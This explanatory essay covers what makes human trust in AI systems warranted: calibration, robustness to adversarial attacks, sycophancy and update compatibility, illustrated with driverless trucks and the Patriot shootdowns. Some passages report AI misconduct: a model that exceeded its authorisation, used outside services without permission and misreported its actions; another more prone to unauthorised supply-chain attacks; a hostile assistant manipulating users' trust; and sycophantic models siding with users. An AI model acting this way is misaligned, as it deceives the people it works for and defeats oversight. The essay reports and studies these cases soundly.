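The rule fails because a calibrated figure can stop being accurate once someone else's figure is known. The AI's 20 per cent is correct over all 15 photographs that receive it, but every object is safe in those to which the soldier gives 75 per cent. Someone who had learned this pattern could get all 32 right from the same two figures.

The theorem concerns guarantees across every possible case. It doesn't show how often real teams meet cases like this one, and following the more confident member may work well most of the time. The result also depends on scoring teams by counting right and wrong answers. If the score is the squared distance between the team's probability and the outcome, averaging the members' probabilities never does worse than the least accurate member.

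With complete certainty, one division of labour is safe. Either the person or the AI makes the decisions, and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. Confidence of 99 per cent isn't enough for the guarantee. Peng and colleagues argue that a team otherwise needs more than calibration. Independent judgements can help, as in Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, in which a majority vote is more accurate than any single juror. But nobody can generally ensure that a person and an AI judge independently.

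The remaining option is to learn from records of what the soldier and the AI each predicted and what happened. An engineer can use these records to build a system that defers to the soldier when it should, much as multicalibration uses them to correct the AI's confidence. But a soldier and a truck on their first convoy together have no such records.

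## Can people see how robust a system is?

Most of a soldier's records of working with a truck will come from ordinary days, however long they work together. The records may include only one dust storm and no enemy attempts to make the truck crash. A user who has rarely seen a system face attacks or unusual conditions therefore has little evidence of its robustness.

### Attacks and changed conditions

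Some failures happen because somebody sets out to fool the system. Konaev and colleagues mention an algorithm that mistook an image of a turtle for a gun after changes to its pixels that the human eye couldn't see. Systems also fail without an attacker, as when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but coped badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle.

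To measure robustness to attack, researchers run a program that alters each test image, within a fixed limit, to try to make the system fail. Digital images store colours as numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly let the program change each number by up to 8, which people hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of images the system still gets right under this attack, while ordinary accuracy is measured on unaltered images. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four methods of attack. A better method might succeed where all four fail, so a system's true robust accuracy may be lower than its score.

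To check how a system handles changed conditions, testers run it on cases unlike those it learned from, such as photographs taken in fog or in another country, and measure how far its accuracy falls. They can include only the changes they think of. A simulation without jaywalkers, for example, can't show how a self-driving car responds to them. Good results on these tests also don't guarantee good results on tests of resistance to attacks, or the reverse. Bunzel (2026) warns in *VanillaBench* that models that resist attacks may perform differently on corrupted images or in new settings.

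### What robustness costs

The main defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which developers attack the system with altered images during training and teach it the right answers. This usually makes the system less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel measured this loss of accuracy for 186 image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024. The table gives averages for three sets of photographs, with 10, 100 and 1,000 categories. The last column compares the classifiers with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design, which typically get almost nothing right under the same attacks.

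| Photographs | Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The losses are approximate, because Bunzel could find an ordinary model of exactly the same design for only about half of the classifiers. If only those classifiers are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points and the others barely change. The robust models' average accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images also rose from 63 per cent in 2019 to 77 per cent in 2024. But the most robust of them still got only 78.8 per cent right, compared with 91 per cent for the best ordinary model.

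Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the strength of the attack. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a model that classifies 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. Its accuracy falls to 80 per cent when an attack can change each colour value by 2, and to 43 per cent when it can change each by 8. A buyer who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge how robust the model is.

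Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites an older explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, in which models learn from features that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. For example, a model might recognise cats partly by a faint texture in their fur. The texture is a good guide in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can erase it. A model that learns to ignore it is harder to fool but slightly worse at recognising cats. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off inherent in adversarial training, but also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. In practice, developers still usually give up some of the accuracy that users see every day to make a model more robust.

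### Two trucks that look alike

Suppose two driverless trucks both handle 95 per cent of normal obstacles correctly, but the robust truck handles 90 per cent of abnormal obstacles correctly and the fragile one only 40 per cent. One obstacle in 100 is abnormal.

| In 10,000 obstacles | Sturdy truck | Fragile truck |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes at 9,900 normal obstacles | 495 | 495 |
| Mistakes at 100 abnormal obstacles | 10 | 60 |
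| All mistakes | 505 | 555 |

The fragile truck makes six times as many mistakes in abnormal conditions, but overall it makes only one extra mistake in every 200 obstacles. A soldier who simply counted mistakes would need about 8,000 obstacles, which would take more than a year at 20 a day, to have a reasonable chance of telling which truck they had. The expected difference would then be 40 mistakes, about twice the typical chance variation in the count. After 100 obstacles, more than half of the soldiers with a fragile truck would not have seen it make any mistakes in abnormal conditions.

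A soldier who kept a separate count for dusty days would learn much faster. Over ten dusty obstacles, the sturdy truck would make about one mistake and the fragile one about six. But this works only if the soldier can recognise abnormal conditions. Dust is easy to see, but nobody in the cab would notice a change to a few pixels.

The calculation also depends on abnormal cases arriving at the same rate, which is unsafe to assume if there is an enemy. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools the truck can paint it on every rock along the road. A year without such failures may mean only that nobody has tried to cause them.

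If greater robustness lowers accuracy in normal conditions, experience can even lead soldiers to prefer the wrong truck. Suppose the sturdy truck handles only 93 per cent of normal obstacles correctly. It now makes 703 mistakes in 10,000 obstacles, compared with the fragile truck's 555, so soldiers will reasonably think it the worse truck. It is still the better choice if a mistake in abnormal conditions does more than about four times as much harm as an ordinary one. That could easily be true in an ambush, but soldiers can't learn it from everyday driving.

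### Guessing from what they have seen

Soldiers who have never driven through dust with the truck will still form an opinion of how it would cope by generalising from what they have seen it do. Konaev and colleagues think one of the hardest problems in the field is ensuring that trust earned in a fixed setting carries over properly to a changing one.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 examples with questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often assumed that abilities go together in a model as they do in a person. For example, people who saw a model work out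 an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 got that economics question right and the arithmetic wrong.

This kind of reasoning can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may give it all three kinds of question. If the questions are split equally, it gets 67 per cent right. The first model gets 100 per cent right because its user gives it only arithmetic.

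Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight real models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched best for users who would use a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, but worst for cautious users, who wanted to be 99 per cent sure. However, the eight scores for cautious users ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 out of 1. Vafa and colleagues also predicted people's beliefs from the survey instead of asking people about these eight models. All eight are now old, and users have had time to learn more about how language models fail, so the result may not hold for current models.

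A newer experiment tested something that should be easier than foreseeing a failure: noticing one that is already on the screen.

### When someone attacks the user's trust

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, considered an attacker who can control how an AI's explanation is worded but can't change the model, the question or the answer. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and a written explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

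In about 65 per cent of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. Their average trust rating in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling the two apart, with average ratings of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, people rated their trust in right answers about 0.4 points higher than in wrong ones.

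On easy questions, trust averaged 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, but on the hardest questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, by 5.10 to 4.76. The most convincing explanations generally read like sober expert advice, while flattery and emotional appeals tended to work less well.

Fan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the wording. Their two main conditions differed in whether the answers were right, so the comparison mostly shows how often people missed errors, not how many of those errors they would have caught if the explanations had been less persuasive. The people who relied on the explanation may also have been the ones who knew too little to spot a mistake. Trust ratings also don't show whether anyone would have acted on the answers.

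Other attackers may want people to trust a good system less. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proposed a way to plan attacks on a model to reduce people's trust and reliance, and found that it worked better than simpler strategies. *Position* (2025) explains that such attacks could work because an attacker who causes a visible error can also make people reject good advice later. For example, an enemy might get soldiers to switch off a driverless truck by making it fail a few times in front of them.

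Users also can't rely on an assistant's record if it might be hostile, because a hostile assistant can behave well for as long as that helps it gain their trust. In *Learning to Lie*, three people worked on trivia questions with an AI assistant, not knowing that it was trying to make them lose. The assistant learned how their trust changed during the game and used this to manipulate the group's decisions. It was tested with two ways of modelling their trust, and it harmed the team's performance with each.

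Making a model more robust to altered inputs helps against some of these attacks, because it leaves an attacker with fewer ways to cause conspicuous failures and fewer wrong answers to justify. But users' judgement still needs its own defences, because this robustness can't stop someone from rewriting an explanation after the model produces it, or protect users from a hostile assistant.

Fan and colleagues suggest that software should check every figure and citation in an explanation and mark those it can't confirm, but they haven't tested this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that adapting an AI's explanations to the user's current level of trust reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent. This result is promising for honest systems, but a hostile system could use the same information about a user's trust to do harm.

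Another possible defence is inoculation, which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they learn to resist it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes doing this with AI failures. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which inoculation also protected people against arguments the lesson hadn't covered. This broader protection would be valuable here because nobody can rehearse every way a system might fail. But the evidence comes from research on persuasion, so it is uncertain whether the protection would extend to people working with AI.

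### A weakness found before release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help, after internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of its actions.

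This behaviour was not robust, since an agent should keep to its limits even when a task becomes difficult. It came with an improvement users would have liked. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

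Customers would probably have noticed the persistence first, because the model would have finished more of their tasks. They might have missed the overstepping, especially if the model's report left it out. A developer who asked for a working program might never have learned that the model had built it using an outside service without permission. OpenAI could look for such behaviour by setting tasks with clear limits and comparing what the model did with what it reported.

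OpenAI's tests therefore revealed a weakness that customers had no chance to experience. Its decision not to launch the model protected them without requiring them to judge it. But this protection depended on OpenAI looking for the problem and being willing to give up a launch. The press reports give no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard.

Users of a released model may have to rely on published tests by outsiders. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI released. In simulations, the model was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people depend on. Someone who uses GPT-6 Astra to write emails is unlikely to see any sign of this.

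## Does a system that responds and adapts to people earn their trust?

Of the six properties on CSET's list, responsiveness is probably the one that users notice most easily. They can tell within minutes whether a system responds to them, but they can use it for years without finding out how robust it is. A driverless truck is responsive if it slows down when the vehicle behind it drops back, and so is a chatbot that asks how yesterday's job interview went.

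Konaev and colleagues connect responsiveness with both cognitive trust, which comes from judging that a system is competent, and emotional trust, which comes from feelings about it, such as liking it. Drawing on earlier research, they write that adaptable, cooperative machines strengthen cognitive trust by raising people's expectations of good performance, and that active listening and personalisation are associated with higher emotional trust. They cite an experiment by Birnbaum and colleagues (2016) in which a robot's responsiveness made people more inclined to approach it and want its company.

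Some of this trust is deserved. Konaev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chiou and Lee as evidence that a machine's cooperative behaviour can improve the whole team's performance, and a truck works better if it adjusts its speed to the soldier behind it. Asking the soldier friendly questions would also be responsive, but it would not help the truck brake. This distinction matters less for most military systems now in the field, which have few human-like features, than for chatbots, which developers increasingly train to be friendly.

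### What warmth does to accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to sound more empathetic, informal and validating while keeping the same facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

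The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on trivia (4.9). In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the research, most models reject the claim that coughing prevents heart attacks, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

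The gap also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The increase is 10 to 30 points according to the paper's abstract, but these averages exceed 10 points only when the user expresses sadness or a wrong belief.

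Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 7.0 points. In the most convincing check, three of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13. Telling a model to be warm, with no further training, also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

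Schlicker and colleagues pointed out that friendliness need not reflect ability. In these experiments, warmth was misleading, because the warmer version of each model was less accurate. A developer who relied on the standard tests would also have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial chatbots, whose developers may use more sophisticated training. The title of the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher said that such training "makes" models less reliable, but the published title says only that it "can" reduce accuracy. The experiments measured the models' warmth and accuracy, but not how much people trusted them.

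### What agreement does to trust

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

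In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that took either their side or the other person's. Those who chatted with the approving model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who chatted with the disapproving one, and half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

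People also trusted the approving model more. In the live chat, they rated it 8 per cent higher on performance trust and 9 per cent higher on moral trust, and they were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. The performance ratings covered whether the model was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, and taking someone's side is not evidence of any of these. Because agreement raised people's opinion of the model's competence as well as their good feeling towards it, a user who tries to ignore their feelings and trust only competence can still be misled.

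In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted the same words less, but approval shifted their judgement just as much.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, not with a neutral response. In the live chat, the disapproving model was instructed to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people disliking a model that condemned them whatever they said. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, and no outsider judged them, so some of the people who became surer that they were right may have been right. The evidence that approval makes judgement worse is stronger for the imagined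 disputes, where people's judgements could at least be compared with a consensus.

When Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately, a friendly tone didn't significantly change how right people felt, and among the ratings of the model, it modestly affected only moral trust. So if warmth training makes people trust a model more, it may do so by making the model agree with them more. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm users' wrong beliefs. But neither group tested whether warmth training increases trust by making models more agreeable to users' views.

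### Can a model be warm and still disagree?

Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users rate agreeable answers highly, so Cheng and colleagues doubt that competition will solve the problem of sycophancy. Public criticism can have some effect. In 2025, OpenAI reversed a change to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns that the model had become too sycophantic.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from the training examples, because people who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses.

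Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful content. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakness on their own test, where warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the model's warm replies calmed the exchange. They report improvements in experiments on four models, which suggests that at least some of the harm comes from the training examples rather than from warmth itself. Their work concerned resistance to manipulation, so it doesn't show that a warm model can be as accurate as a neutral one.

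### A machine that keeps learning

A system can also adapt by changing how it does its job. Suppose the driverless truck has always stopped at obstacles, and the soldier behind it keeps just enough distance to stop too. After a month on the road, the truck learns that swerving is usually faster and safer. The truck may now drive better, but the soldier's habits no longer suit the way it drives.

Heather Roff and David Danks made the general argument in *Trust but Verify*, a 2018 article about autonomous weapons. They distinguish trust that needs only predictability, which people can have in any tool, from the deeper trust people place in one another because they understand each other's values, beliefs and dispositions. An autonomous weapon must respond to situations that nobody foresaw, so soldiers can't predict it well enough for the first kind. The second kind takes repeated interactions,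 and if the weapon keeps learning, its dispositions may change while soldiers are still getting to know them. Roff and Danks, quoted by Konaev and colleagues, say "the battlespace is a dangerous place" to work out a changing weapon's preferences. They add that the way armed forces now buy weapons and train people to use them leaves no room for this deeper trust to develop.

Soldiers don't trust a human driver less for getting better at spotting mines. Learning threatens trust when it changes something that other people were counting on, especially if they don't know about the change. The presentation *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, by Roff and Danks, distinguishes autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning, which suggests a partial remedy. An army could let the truck plan its own route but stop it from learning during a mission, then test any changes and tell the drivers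 about them before the next mission. Chatbot developers mostly work this way already, changing the underlying model by releasing new versions. That makes the changes easier to test, but users still have to adjust to them.

### When a better AI makes a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team of person and AI less accurate, because people learn where the AI tends to fail and the update can make that knowledge wrong.

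For example, a soldier and an AI judge whether a truck can safely drive over 100 objects, of which 60 are rocks and 40 are debris. The original AI is right about every rock but only half of the debris. The soldier alone would be right about 80 per cent of each type, and has learned to accept the AI's answers about rocks and ignore its answers about debris. Together they get 60 + 32 = 92 right. An ordinary update then makes the AI perfect on debris but wrong about six of the rocks.

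| Version of the AI | Rocks right (of 60) | Debris right (of 40) | AI alone | Team with the soldier's old habits | Team once the soldier has relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 80 | 92 | 92 |
| Ordinary update | 54 | 40 | 94 | 86 | 94 |
| Compatible update | 60 | 33 | 93 | 92 | 93 |

The AI improves from 80 to 94, but the team falls from 92 to 86. The soldier accepts the AI's six new mistakes about rocks and doesn't benefit from its improvement on debris, because they still ignore it there. Relearning when to trust the AI may be slow, since about a third of soldiers would see no mistake in their first ten rocks.

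The proposed fix is to retrain the AI with an extra penalty for new errors. In simplified form, training then tries to minimise:

penalty for all errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and higher values protect more of what users have learned to rely on. At higher values, the AI may lose some accuracy elsewhere, as the compatible update does on debris. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested standard training methods in three high-stakes fields and found that the resulting updates were not compatible with users' experience. Adding the penalty let developers choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

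How much accuracy to trade for compatibility depends partly on how often the AI is updated. If the soldier needs 100 objects to relearn, the ordinary update leads to six fewer correct decisions than the original during that time and two more per 100 afterwards, so it breaks even after 400 objects and overtakes the compatible update after 700. A developer who releases a new version every few hundred decisions should therefore prefer the compatible update. If the AI will stay unchanged for years, it makes more sense to accept the temporary drop and warn users about rocks.

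The penalty also treats every previously correct answer as equally important, although the soldier in the example never relied on the AI's answers about debris. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes fitting the penalty to each user. One test used groups from a dataset, such as wives and unmarried people, in place of individual users. It compared eight ways of personalising the penalty, which ranged from making the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility 6 per cent worse on average to making it 10 per cent better. Results varied widely between groups.

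Users may also miss things about an old version that have nothing to do with errors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a more capable model. Many users complained that the new model felt colder, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Only months earlier, it had reversed the update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The complaints came from people who felt strongly enough to protest, so they are a poor guide to what most users thought. A penalty for new errors might have spared some trouble for some users who had built their ways of working around the old model, but it would not have helped those who missed its warmth.

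## What shapes trust apart from the machine?

Not every ChatGPT user missed GPT-4o, although they had all used the same model. Some of the difference must come from the users themselves or from their circumstances. Konaev and colleagues sort such influences using a scheme that Hoff and Bashir developed in a review of research on trust in automation. It has three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, personality and culture.
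- Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind at the time.
- Learned trust comes from past experience with automation, including training.

A survey of 18,000 adults found that younger people trusted AI more than older people did. Konaev and colleagues point out that this difference could reflect either generation or age. If it is generational, wariness of AI will fade from the armed forces as older officers retire, but if it comes with age, today's trusting recruits will grow warier as they rise to command.

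Trust also depends on the situation. People tend to trust machines too much in emergencies or when they are multitasking, even when other signs suggest that the machine is wrong. In a partly driverless convoy, the remaining soldiers have more to watch and decide than in a fully manned one, and people make more automation bias errors under a heavy workload. Taking some drivers off the road protects them, but it may make the remaining soldiers more likely to trust the trucks too much.

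People also carry learned trust from one machine to another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), another CSET report, cites a study in which drivers who started with a more capable automated system tended to use it as their baseline for trusting other systems. It also describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and became so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew nobody recommended using it that way.

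The scheme lists influences on trust but doesn't estimate how much each one matters. Learned trust depends partly on how well machines have performed, so engineers have some control over it.

### What surveys of attitudes miss

In the survey of 18,000 adults, 70 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. Konaev and colleagues worry that similar differences between allies could hamper multinational operations if some countries' commanders are more reluctant than others to use AI. But they also cite research on attitudes towards robots in which Americans had the most positive views. Both results predate ChatGPT and concern a whole class of machines, so they are a poor guide to how an American officer would treat a particular system today.

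A newer comparison shows that people's general attitude to AI can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets' answers with those given to the same questions in 2022 by 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public.

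Both groups also identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Although their attitude scores were nearly the same, the public relied on the AI far more than the cadets did, changing their answer after its advice 12.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent for the cadets. The paper's summary table gives higher rates for all advice, 23 and 14 per cent, but the gap is still large.

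Differences between the cadets and the public cancelled out in the average score. The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did, but they were more doubtful about its accuracy. The share of the public who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans was 26.6 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while among the cadets it was 6.9 points smaller.

Even a question about accuracy leaves out most of what determines how much people rely on a particular system. One person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of an armed drone. Someone who thinks highly of AI may still ignore its advice on a task they do well themselves. And nobody can say whether 25 or 70 per cent is closer to the right level of trust, because the question doesn't specify a system anyone could test.

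### A little knowledge of AI

The aircraft task comes from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The participants were about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

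After giving an answer, participants usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. People changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They measured knowledge of AI with two quiz questions, familiarity by where people had heard about AI, and experience by whether they had programmed or used AI applications. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of how likely people were to change their answer after advice from an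 AI.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On every measure, people in the middle of the range were the most willing to change their answer. The drop in willingness at the upper end is less certain than the table suggests, because few people scored that high. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale that runs to 1, and only 25 out of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

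Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily mean relying on an AI too much. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice was right only about half the time, however they had described the adviser. The participants did little better, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. For most of them, changing an answer was therefore about as good a choice as keeping it. The experiment shows that people's background in AI affects how much they rely on it, but not which people relied on it appropriately.

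The same point complicates the comparison with the West Point cadets. They got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the matched public, so they had better reason to keep their own answers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that the cadets' education, which includes working with AI, made their trust better calibrated, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft.

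The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 per cent male and the public 43 per cent, and the public had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter much, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But deciding whether to believe an AI may well depend on experience with AI, which many people gained in that time.

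One result does favour the cadets, who took account of how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described it as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Testing is normally relevant to whether to trust advice, but it couldn't help the cadets here because the well-tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others.

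### One display for every driver?

People who respond differently to the same advice may also need different displays. Konaev and colleagues describe an Army Research Laboratory study that sorted people into four groups before they took part in automated driving scenarios. The researchers grouped them by demographics, personality, responses to uncertainty, and first impressions of how much trust, stress and work the automation would involve. An analysis of facial expressions then showed that the groups reacted differently to the same automation.

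The researchers concluded that changing a display, or having a vehicle communicate its intentions, may be unnecessary for some people and may affect groups differently. For example, a nervous soldier might want a driverless truck to announce every swerve, while a calmer soldier might find the announcements distracting and turn them off.

An engineer could build a display that adapts to its user, but the army would then have to find out what each soldier needs, perhaps by testing soldiers before assigning them a truck. The study is only modest evidence that this would be worth the effort, because facial expressions, like heart rate, can reflect things other than trust. The study is a better reason to test a display on many kinds of people than to give up on finding one that suits most of them.

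### The Patriot shootdown of April 2003

Soldiers' trust in a machine also depends on the army they serve in. Konaev and colleagues illustrate this with the Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, which fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recounts what happened next. He is an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades and investigated the accidents afterwards. Commanders had their units put the launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. They wanted a second look before each engagement. On 2 April, that safeguard failed:

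1. Two US Navy F/A-18s approached the Patriot batteries in central Iraq after a mission over Baghdad.
2. The Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile, but there was no missile.
3. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, he wanted to prepare to fire, not to fire.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired a few seconds later.
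5. The interceptor searched for a missile and found one of the F/A-18s. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

Accounts of the false alarm differ. Konaev and colleagues write that the system misclassified the leading aircraft as a missile. Hawley blames electromagnetic interference for a track where there was nothing. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". Software that was better at telling aircraft from missiles might have prevented a misclassification, but not necessarily a ghost track.

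Investigators partly attributed the shootdowns to operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues find all three layers of trust in the case. The operators were young and junior, they feared a chemical attack, and their training had given them too little practice telling friendly aircraft from threats. Army air defence culture also encouraged them to trust the system.

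The tactical director's order doesn't fit this diagnosis very well. If Hawley is right, the director meant to keep the decision to fire in human hands, and either didn't know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire by itself. He misjudged what the system would do next, rather than too readily believing what it reported. A separate firing control would have let him prepare the launchers without committing to fire. Over-trust better describes the decision to leave the system in automatic mode ten days after it had helped to kill a friendly crew.

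The right level of trust is also hard to determine. Ding recounts that in 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. If every missed missile did that much harm, and every mistaken shot killed one pilot, a crew should fire whenever the chance of a real missile was above 1 in 29. Most missiles would do less harm, so the threshold would usually be higher. Still, firing at a doubtful target doesn't prove that a crew believed the machine, just as shutting down an engine after a false fire alarm didn't prove that the pilots believed the alarm.

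After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. In his view, the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles. In little more than a week, the Americans had gone from relying on the system too much to hardly using it, although the system itself had not changed.

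### Two services with similar machines

The Navy's automated air defence system, AEGIS, can also identify threats and fire at them without human input. The two systems work so similarly that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute much of the difference in how people use them to the services themselves.

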